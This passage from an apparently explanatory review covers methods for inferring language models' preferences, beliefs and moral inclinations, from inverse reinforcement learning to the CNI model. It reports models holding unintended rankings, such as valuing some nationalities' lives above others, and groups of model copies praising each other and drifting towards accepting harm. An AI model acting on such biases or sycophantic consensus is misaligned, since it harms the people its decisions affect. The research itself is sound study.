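When the multiplier is 2, both players choose each move half the time in equilibrium. All six models chose Top in close to half of their replies overall, but they weren't randomising. Foster found that as Row, each model picked the first-listed move in at least 96 per cent of replies, the habit already described for Gemma 4. The same habit explains Nemotron's shares of Left near 47 per cent, since as Column it chose the first-listed move in 95.5 per cent of replies.

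A model that picks a definite move may be choosing not to randomise, or may be unable to. The task with stated probabilities, described earlier, tests only the ability to randomise, because it has no opponent and no prizes. Across nine stated probabilities, the reasoning models' choice frequencies were off by 16 to 19 percentage points on average, mainly because they nearly always picked the likelier letter. Giving them a random number generator cut the average error to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce. Showing them their own past choices helped less. When told to choose one letter with probability one third, Gemma filled a quota rather than choosing independently each time. It picked the letter exactly three times in ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12.

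In matching pennies with a multiplier of 4, Gemma and Haiku chose their moves with nearly the same frequencies until they were offered the random number generator. Haiku then drew a number in almost every decision and came within about two points of equilibrium on average. Gemma drew one in only 7 per cent of decisions at the higher multipliers and kept choosing Top. Gemma had used the generator accurately when the prompt stated the probabilities, so it departed from equilibrium in the game because it chose a definite move, not because it could not randomise.

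Haiku's results are harder to interpret, because offering a generator may have suggested randomising. When Foster told Haiku to choose a letter with probability one half and gave it no generator, Haiku picked that letter 63 per cent of the time. A failed attempt at even mixing wouldn't obviously produce Top in 98 per cent of replies, so the generator probably changed which strategy Haiku chose as well as how accurately Haiku carried it out. Asking Haiku to state its intended probabilities before it moves, with and without the generator, would test this.

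## Recovering preferences when beliefs are also unknown

A choice under uncertainty depends on how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is and how much it values each one. If a model recommends a scan for a patient with mild symptoms, the recommendation alone doesn't show whether the model gives illness a high probability, or gives it a low probability but rates a missed case as very bad. Even a researcher who knows the model's exact beliefs can recover only part of its preferences from its choices.

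### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists call inferring preferences from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. They represent preferences as a *reward function*, which assigns points to each step an agent might take. A *policy* maps each situation to an act, and an optimal policy earns the most points in total, with later points counting for less. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always has more than one member, and it always includes the function that assigns zero to every step, which fits any behaviour because it makes all policies optimal.

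Other members of the set look more like real preferences. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a point to a robot by 0.9, and the robot's route may pass through a station where it can't stop. If we add 9 points for arriving at the station and deduct 10 for leaving it on the next step, the deduction counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on arrival, so the two changes cancel out and the best route stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the robot's choice of route whether it likes being at the station. Computer scientists call this kind of change *potential shaping*.

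Ng and Russell's result assumes that the agent chooses optimally and that the observer knows how the environment works. Watching the agent in other environments narrows the set of reward functions that could explain its choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents whose choices contain a particular kind of noise, and resolved the ambiguity by observing behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. An observer can change a language model's environment just by writing a new prompt with different odds or payoffs.

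### Preferences and mistakes

Preferences are much harder to recover if the agent may choose badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that turns the first into the second, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

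Suppose a model always picks the safer of two portfolios. All of these accounts fit:

| What the model wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Safety | Takes the best option |
| Risk | Takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Takes the safer portfolio whatever it wants |
| To do whatever it in fact does | Takes the best option |

If an agent is known to choose optimally, observing its choices in enough different environments would determine its reward function except for the zero point and the unit. No number of environments is enough when the agent's rationality is unknown, because the accounts in the table all predict the same choices for the model in every environment.

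Choosing the simplest account that fits an AI's choices does not reliably identify what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Every account that fits must generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. An account in which the AI wants nothing and follows the policy anyway adds almost nothing to that program, so it is about as simple as an account can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so an account in which the AI wants safety and chooses well is about as simple as one in which it wants risk and chooses badly.

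These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Recovering preferences requires assuming something that behaviour can't establish, such as what counts as roughly rational choice. For a language model, a fairly mild assumption may be enough. A model that correctly works out the best option when a prompt specifies the aim probably doesn't pick the worst option by its own standards. Its correct answers don't prove this, because they are just more behaviour that a planner has to explain, but a planner that picks the best option when given an aim and the worst one otherwise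 would be very strange.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Once a researcher has assumed a planner, she can learn more from some kinds of data than from others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward would go undetected even with unlimited data. The table gives some of their results, ignoring rewards for impossible steps.

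| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every optimal act in every situation | Any change that keeps the same acts optimal |
| Choice probabilities in every situation, with logit errors | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an act's possible outcomes without changing its expected value |
| Comparisons of partial courses of action, without errors | Multiplying by a positive number, and in some environments other changes |
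| Comparisons of partial courses of action, with logit errors | None |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses of action | Multiplying by a positive number, and potential shaping that is equal in all starting situations |

Comparisons with errors reveal more about a model's preferences than comparisons without them. If a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and A over C 95 per cent of the time, logit errors imply that the gap in value between A and C is much larger than the gap between A and B. An error-free model would choose A every time, which would show only that A is best. This advantage depends on the errors being logit, and the two rows with logit errors also assume that the researcher knows how sharply choices respond to value.

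The undetected changes can matter in a new environment. Suppose an act succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure gives the act an expected value of 5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure. If the act later succeeds 90 per cent of the time, its expected value is 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards may depend on an act's outcome as well as on the act, a reward function that fits the old choices perfectly can give an act any value wherever the odds change. A researcher who wants to predict a model's choices at new odds therefore has to vary the odds in her test.

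Some ambiguity is harmless, because most of these kinds of data are still enough to work out the best policy in the environment where the researcher collected them. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they rank outcomes without showing whether a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is preferable to the middle one. Combining kinds of data that leave different ambiguities also helps, but most kinds leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment.

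### Why only ratios are identified

In a random utility model with logit errors, choice probabilities depend only on $\lambda(U_1-U_2)$, the difference in utility multiplied by the sharpness of choice. The probabilities stay the same if we double every utility and halve $\lambda$, or if we add the same number to every utility. So the data identify ratios of utility differences but not the utilities themselves.

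Suppose a researcher fixes $\lambda$ at 1 and estimates the penalties two models assign to diagnostic errors, with a correct diagnosis set to zero. The first model's estimated penalties are 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case, and the second's are 3 and 12. Both models treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The second model may care three times as much about both errors, or it may choose more consistently, and the researcher can't tell which from its choices.

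### One threshold, two explanations

So far the researcher has known what the agent believes. Suppose now that a model must diagnose a patient as ill or healthy and thinks that the probability of illness is $p$. Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. The model switches at the probability $p^*$ where the two are equal, so

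$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{alarm}}} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

If a model diagnoses illness once the probability it assigns to illness exceeds 0.2, it counts a missed case as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the 0.2 instead comes from hospital records, and the model assigns 0.4 where the records give 0.2, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A researcher who assumed that the model's beliefs matched the records would wrongly conclude that the ratio was 4.

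Observing more patients may not help. Suppose the model overestimates the odds of illness by the same factor, 8/3, for every patient. With a cost ratio of 1.5, it makes exactly the same diagnoses as a model with accurate beliefs and a ratio of 4. If both models make logit errors, their rates of diagnosing illness would in theory differ, but not by much. If $\lambda$ is 1 for the accurate model and 1.6 for the other, and a false alarm costs 1 for both, the rates differ by at most about seven percentage points for patients whose true probability of illness is between 5 and 95 per cent. This difference is evidence only if the errors are really logit.

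### Asking for beliefs and decisions separately

The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), using four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one conversation, they described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. In another, they gave the same description and asked for a diagnosis, which the model could defer. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities and assuming logit errors in the choices.

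The option to defer adds a second threshold. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.3 for a deferral, a model that minimizes expected loss calls the patient healthy when the probability of illness is below 0.075, calls the patient ill when it is above 0.7, and defers in between. The two thresholds determine the ratios between the three losses.

In several tasks, the models deferred almost every time, so the estimated penalty for deferring was close to zero relative to the penalty for a false alarm. These decisions reveal little about how the models weigh false alarms against missed cases, because the models rarely risk either. The models were also asked what they would decide if they could not defer, and those answers could provide the missing information.

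Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state how much weight a missed case should get relative to a false alarm. All four stated a higher weight than their decisions implied. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best decision given its stated probabilities and each of these weights.

| Model | Costs the model stated in general | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt included its own probability |
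|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. A high score can also come from a model that hardly weighs costs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs on 98.6 per cent of diabetes cases and its stated costs on none. A model that deferred for nearly every patient could produce this result, since a deferral cost near zero would fit almost all its decisions.

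The low scores for stated costs don't necessarily mean that the models misdescribe themselves, because the models were asked what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system. A person might sincerely say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not act that way. Asking a model to predict its own decisions for particular patients would test its self-knowledge more directly.

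The cost estimates also depend on whether the model acts on the probability it states. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 per cent. They also drew on an earlier test of whether the true diagnosis helps to predict a model's decision once its stated probability is known. If it does, the decision reflects information that the stated probability leaves out. But a model that states 0.2 and consistently acts as if the probability were 0.4 would pass both checks, because its stated probability still determines its decision, and this error would turn a cost ratio of 1.5 into 4.

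Stating the probability in the prompt made the models' decisions more consistent, but it also changed the costs those decisions implied. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The researchers had predicted how much accurate probabilities would improve decisions if the costs stayed fixed, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, though part of that rise is automatic because the refitted costs come from the decisions they are meant to explain. An intervention aimed at a model's beliefs can therefore change its apparent preferences too.

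Telling the models which costs to use worked only partly. Their implied cost ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to move too little, and Llama to move too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the instructed ratio.

### Identified, but hardly better estimated

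Another remedy is to add questions that ask the model to choose between lotteries with stated odds. If the model accepts those odds, its choices depend only on its utilities. A researcher can estimate the utilities from these choices and then use them to infer the model's beliefs from other choices.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how much this helps. His model includes beliefs, utilities and a sensitivity parameter, which plays the role of $\lambda$. He fixes the utility scale by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. When all the choices involve unstated odds, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can predict nearly the same choices. Helzner proved that adding sufficiently varied lotteries with known odds identifies the utilities.

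He then simulated 100 decision makers with three possible outcomes. Replacing 25 of 50 choices under unstated odds with 25 lottery choices narrowed the interval around the estimated utilities by only about 0.8 per cent, and did not make the estimates of utilities or sensitivity more accurate. By contrast, increasing the number of choices under unstated odds from 25 to 50 reduced the error in estimated sensitivity by 27 per cent.

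The lotteries may have helped so little because 25 answers can hardly distinguish a utility of 0.3 from one of 0.6. Suppose the model chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. With a sensitivity of 1, which was typical of the simulated decision makers, it takes the certain outcome 45 per cent of the time if that outcome's utility is 0.3, and 52 per cent of the time if it is 0.6. The margin of error with 25 answers is about 20 percentage points, much larger than this difference. More answers would help, as would a model that chooses more consistently. Better lotteries would also help, since Helzner did not choose his to be as informative as possible.

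In Helzner's tests of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no number of answers would have identified the models' beliefs. The models chose among 30 insurance claims or 30 gambles, so their choices could provide at most 29 independent contrasts in expected utility, but the statistical model had at least 64 free parameters for beliefs. Helzner could still estimate sensitivity, and he used it to compare a model's choices at different temperatures.

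### Expected utility or prospect theory

Lotteries with stated odds can also show whether a model follows expected utility theory. The main alternative is *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) developed to describe human choices. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$, which tends to be higher than $p$ when $p$ is small and lower when $p$ is large.

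A *common-ratio pair* can tell the theories apart:

| Question | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 dollars for certain | 400 dollars with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | 300 dollars with probability 0.25 | 400 dollars with probability 0.2 |

Question 2 divides both probabilities in question 1 by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, an agent that maximises expected utility takes the 300 dollars in question 1 when $u(300) > 0.8\,u(400)$. In question 2 it takes the smaller prize when $0.25\,u(300) > 0.2\,u(400)$, which is the same condition. The agent therefore takes the smaller prize in both questions or the larger prize in both, however much it dislikes risk.

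Under prospect theory, an agent can switch. Suppose it values money in proportion to the amount but weights probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 as 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. In question 1, the larger prize is worth 0.61 × 400 = 244, so the agent takes the certain 300. In question 2, the smaller prize is worth 0.29 × 300 = 87 and the larger is worth 0.26 × 400 = 104, so it takes the larger. Many people make this switch. An agent that doesn't switch may still follow prospect theory, because other weights and values predict the same choice in both questions.

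An agent that maximises expected utility can also show this switch if it makes errors. Suppose its errors are logit and it takes the certain 300 dollars 88 per cent of the time. In question 2 the difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large, so it takes the smaller prize 62 per cent of the time. If a researcher asks each question once, there is a 33 per cent chance that this agent makes the switch prospect theory predicts and only a 7 per cent chance that it makes the opposite switch. Asking each question many times solves this problem, because an expected-utility agent with logit errors chooses the same prize more often than not in both questions.

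Even a clear switch in a model's choices doesn't show what caused it. A model that treats a stated probability of 0.8 as 0.61 may be applying a decision weight to 0.8, or it may believe the true probability is lower than stated.

Prospect theory also predicts that people take more risks when facing losses than when facing gains. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested this prediction on GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, with safe, moderate and risky options of equal expected value. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option in the three civilian scenarios.

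| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Only the championship game fits the prediction, and all five models did the opposite in the career scenario. Most military scenarios showed a weaker effect in the predicted direction. The effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form. He concludes that the models' attitude to risk comes from the language of each scenario.

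The championship result is also weaker evidence for prospect theory than it looks. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a lead of half a point. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. Expected utility theory allows a coach who cares only about winning the title to play safe in the tied game and gamble when far behind, because options with the same expected number of points can give different chances of winning. A common-ratio pair avoids this problem because the prizes and the starting position are the same in both questions.

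### Risk aversion in token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster estimated models' risk aversion from their choices between portfolios, using logits when available. They assumed that each option's logit equals its utility times an unknown positive constant $\kappa$, plus a term shared by all options in the prompt. Because $\kappa$ is unknown, the scale problem remains, but comparing questions can remove it.

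Suppose a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus $a$ times its variance, where $a$ measures risk aversion. Portfolio A returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and B returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. The logit of A exceeds that of B by

$$\kappa\,[(5-100a)-(12-400a)] = \kappa\,(300a-7)$$

Many combinations of $\kappa$ and $a$ fit a gap of 0.5. Lowering B's return to 8 per cent changes the formula to $\kappa(300a-3)$. If the gap then rises to 1.5, only $\kappa$ = 0.25 and $a$ = 0.03 fit both gaps. A choice of A in the original question would have shown only that $a$ was above about 0.023.

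All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk averse, though the degree differed between developers. The models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and ranked portfolios consistently. The strength of their preferences was less stable and could change with an option's position or when a clearly worse third option was added. Such changes can affect the estimate of $a$, which depends on the size of the logit gaps as well as their direction.

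Beliefs can affect these estimates too, even though the prompt states the returns. If a model treats the stated 12 per cent return as 8 per cent, it prefers A whenever $a$ is above 0.01. A researcher who assumed the model used the stated figure would overestimate its risk aversion. Choices between portfolios described only by their average return and standard deviation also can't distinguish expected utility from prospect theory, because the descriptions give no probabilities to weight.

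Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open-weight model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. Models trained this way would be good test cases for estimation methods, because the researcher knows in advance what degree of risk aversion the method should find.

### Rankings that don't work as incentives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured much broader preferences than attitudes to risk. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and receiving a horse, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The choices formed coherent rankings, some of which included preferences that developers had not intended, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above others. Models that pursued such preferences as goals would be a serious safety problem.

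Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect what models do. They collected pairwise choices from seven models in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, with the groups differing by religion, nationality or animal species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and domain.

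The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

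| Prompts compared | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for high- versus low-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect was small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement with high-ranked outcomes, but 25 improved when the prompt urged the model to make an effort, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can affect quality. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so this effect may come from that training rather than from a general tendency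 to work towards preferred outcomes.

These results limit what we can conclude from coherent rankings. The fitted utilities describe a model's answers to comparison questions and predict its answers to new ones very well. They don't show that the model will work harder for what it ranks highly. They also don't measure how much the model cares, because the fit determines differences in utility only relative to the randomness in the model's choices. A model could rank one outcome above another with near-perfect consistency even if the difference mattered very little to it.

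The experiment doesn't rule out an effect on other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a donation resembles answering a comparison question much more than writing a better essay does.

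Beliefs could also explain the lack of an effect. The promise gives a model a reason to write better only if the model believes that the sponsor exists and that better writing will raise its chance of winning. A model that thought the competition was made up would write equally well for either outcome, however strongly it preferred one. Researchers could ask each model, in a separate conversation, how likely it thinks the sponsor is to pay and how much trying harder would improve its chance of winning. If the models that believed the promise still wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, disbelief would be a much less likely explanation.

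## Separating moral principles that recommend the same act

A single answer to a moral dilemma, like a choice under uncertainty, can have several explanations. In the *footbridge* version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the respondent pushes a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Psychologists call pushing the *utilitarian* answer, because it saves more lives, and refusing the *deontological* answer, because it obeys the rule against killing. But a respondent may push because they care a great deal about saving lives or because killing bothers them very little. For example, people with strong psychopathic traits choose the utilitarian answer more often than others do (Gawronski and Ng, 2024, *Beyond Trolleyology*), and an unusual concern for the greater good is unlikely to be the reason.

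Refusing to push the man off the bridge is ambiguous too, because the respondent may be obeying the rule or may dislike intervening in anything. Gawronski and Ng separate these explanations by reversing the dilemma. The man is now about to fall in front of the trolley, where his body would stop it, and the respondent can save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who gives priority to the norm of protecting him grabs his arm, while someone who prefers inaction lets him fall.

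A language model's share of utilitarian answers is equally ambiguous, and asking it hundreds more trolley problems with the same structure won't help.

### Adding dilemmas in which both principles forbid the harm

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) used *process dissociation*, a method from memory research, to separate concern for outcomes from regard for rules. They gave people ten standard dilemmas and ten altered versions. In one standard dilemma, a driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. The altered version replaces the old woman with a group of children. Swerving then breaks the rule and does more harm than not swerving, so anyone who still accepts it is following neither principle.

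The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides an answer with probability $U$. If it doesn't, regard for the rule leads the respondent to reject the harm with probability $D$. If neither decides, the respondent accepts the harm. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, give the equations that follow:

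$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{added}) = U + (1-U)D \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{standard}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and dividing the standard rejection rate by $1-U$ then gives $D$. Take two respondents, Ana and Ben, who both reject the harm in 30 per cent of the standard dilemmas:

| | Rejects harm, standard dilemmas | Rejects harm, added dilemmas | Outcomes, $U$ | Rules, $D$ |
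|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 |

Ana and Ben would look identical on the standard dilemmas alone. The added dilemmas show that Ana rarely accepts harm unless it does some good, while Ben accepts it half the time even when it makes things worse.

The difference in $D$ is less certain because it depends on assuming that outcomes take priority over the rule. If the rule takes priority and outcomes matter only when the rule doesn't determine the choice, the same answers give both respondents a $D$ of 0.3, with a $U$ of 0.86 for Ana and 0.29 for Ben. Both versions fit the answers perfectly, so the data show that Ana responds more to outcomes, but not that she has more regard for rules.

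Experiments suggest that the two numbers measure different things in people. Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants a distracting mental task lowered $U$ without changing $D$, while encouraging empathy raised $D$ without changing $U$. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway reports that people with antisocial traits give more utilitarian answers because they have a lower $D$, not a higher $U$.

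$D$ still combines regard for rules with reluctance to act, because in all these dilemmas the rule forbids acting. A respondent who never intervenes gets a $U$ of 0 and a $D$ of 1, the same as someone who would never break the rule.

### Crossing what the norm demands with what does most good

The *CNI model* adds a preference for inaction. Its name stands for consequences, norms and inaction. It uses four versions of each dilemma, which combine a norm that forbids or demands the act with consequences that favour or oppose it. In one example, the respondent runs a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus:

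| | Acting has the better consequences | Acting has the worse consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm forbids acting:** give the student a drug that stops the virus spreading but kills her | The virus kills children and the elderly | The virus causes stomach cramps |
| **Norm demands acting:** send her home for treatment that saves her life but may spread the virus | The virus causes stomach cramps in others | The virus kills children and the elderly |

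The model is a probability tree with three steps:

1. With probability $C$, the respondent chooses whatever has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability $N$, the respondent does what the norm requires.
3. Otherwise, the respondent refuses to act with probability $I$ and acts with probability $1-I$.

An $I$ above 0.5 means a preference for inaction, and one below 0.5 means a preference for action. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports $C$ = 0.120, $N$ = 0.249 and $I$ = 0.451 for a group of human participants. The last column shows how often people with those values would act.

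| Norm and consequences | Probability of acting | With the human values |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids, better | $C+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 48% |
| Forbids, worse | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 36% |
| Demands, better | $C+(1-C)N+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 70% |
| Demands, worse | $(1-C)N+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 58% |

Better consequences raise the rate of acting by 12 percentage points, and a norm that demands the act instead of forbidding it raises the rate by 22 points. The model fits three parameters to four observed rates, which leaves one prediction to test, that better consequences have the same effect under both kinds of norm.

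The extra parameter reveals effects that standard dilemmas hide. Gawronski and Ng pooled several studies and found that people respond less to norms, but also lean more towards inaction, when asked "would you do this?" instead of "is this acceptable?". In a trolley problem, the first change makes people more likely to choose the harmful action and the second makes them less likely to, so the two can cancel out. Researchers who compare language models should therefore ask each model the same question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) treats what is right, what people would do and what the model itself would do as three separate questions.

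### Criticisms of the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin, the model's main critics, found that participants often disagreed with its designers about which option a norm required or which had the better consequences. Gawronski and Ng reply that the parameters describe answers that conform to a rule, whether or not the respondent had the rule in mind, which is Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by it. A check of each scenario showed that answers responded to the changes in norms and consequences in every scenario except one about an abduction, which Gawronski and Ng advise leaving out.

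The order of the steps is arbitrary, as it is in process dissociation. Baron and Goodwin argued that putting norms before consequences can reverse a study's conclusions. Gawronski and Ng answer that this comparison used a different model, and that all the results of the original CNI article held up when its data were re-analysed with the order switched. The example of Ana and Ben shows that the order can still matter for other data. The *CAN algorithm* avoids the problem by taking simple differences. Its score for consequences is the rate of acting when consequences favour acting minus the rate when they don't, and its score for norms is the rate of acting when norms demand the act minus the rate when they forbid it.

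Baron and Goodwin also object that the model depends on "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences. Gawronski and Ng reject the label, since someone who dislikes intervening will give such answers, but they accept the statistical point. If a respondent always chooses the better consequences, $C$ is 1 and the model's later steps are never reached, so the data can't determine $N$ or $I$. This is likely to matter more for language models than for people, because a language model may answer with perfect consistency.

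The hardest problem to fix is that the model treats prohibitions and demands as equally strong. Many deontologists think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. A respondent might ignore consequences, obey prohibitions with probability 0.4 and demands with probability 0.1, and otherwise act half the time. She would then act in 30 per cent of the dilemmas where the norm forbids acting and 55 per cent of those where the norm demands it. An $N$ of 0.25 and an $I$ of 0.6 predict the same rates, so fitting the model would indicate a preference for inaction that she doesn't have. The check on fit can't detect this error, because consequences still have the same effect under both norms.

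One group of researchers estimated the influence of demands and prohibitions separately by letting participants skip dilemmas. Unexpectedly, demands had more influence. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the answers, since 74 per cent of skips came in dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict. But they agree that the worry about unequal norms is justified.

*CAN Algorithm* notes that the original 24 dilemmas are also too few to give reliable estimates for individual people. A researcher can sample a language model's answer to each dilemma hundreds of times, but the 24 dilemmas come from only six stories, and the extended set comes from twelve.

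### Language models alone and in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma over six rounds. The models rated each act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Groups gave higher ratings to harmful acts that served the greater good than the models did alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 in dilemmas involving direct personal harm, but made no significant difference when the harm was indirect.

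The models also rated their agreement with statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures willingness to harm some people to help a greater number (*instrumental harm*) separately from equal concern for everyone (*impartial beneficence*). The table shows the change in log-odds from single models to groups, so a positive number means that groups gave higher ratings. The label "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

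| Model | Sacrificial dilemmas | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 3.35 | −0.27 (n.s.) |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | −0.43 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 1.43 | −0.23 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 1.67 | −1.15 |

In five of the six models, groups were more willing to accept harm, and none showed a significant rise in impartial beneficence. This looks more like weaker regard for rules than stronger concern for outcomes. But Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial beneficence rose significantly across all the models together, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for each model.

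They also used the CNI dilemmas, which could have helped to settle the matter, but they compared average ratings for each type of dilemma and reported no estimates of $C$, $N$ or $I$. Across all the models, ratings rose significantly only where the act had the better consequences and respected the norm (coefficient 0.33, p = 0.045). They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But in those dilemmas a higher $C$, a higher $N$ and a lower $I$ all make acting more likely, so we can't tell from the rise which of them changed. To show a higher $C$, they would need to find a wider gap between ratings of acts with better and worse consequences, under both kinds of norm.

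GPT-4.1's ratings rose only where the act broke a norm for the sake of better consequences. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the trolley problem, because more concern for outcomes, less regard for norms or less reluctance to act would each produce it. In human groups, by contrast, a study by Rokosz and colleagues fitted the full CNI model and found that the change came only from greater sensitivity to consequences.

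The copies may also have persuaded each other to give higher ratings. In one discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues reproduce, a parent must choose which of two children to hand over for a fatal experiment, or lose both. The copies repeatedly praise each other's reasoning, and their ratings rise from 2 to 6. Starting some groups from a high rating would show whether discussion favours the greater good or just pushes ratings further in the direction they first move.

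### Classifying the reasons that models write

Researchers can also classify the reasons a model gives, although these may not be the reasons that produced its choice. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. Another language model sorted the reasons given into 16 kinds, eight consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

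Comparing their reasons can separate models that make the same choice. One model may save a child because the child has more years to live, and another because children are vulnerable. Samway and colleagues count the first reason as consequentialist and the second as deontological.

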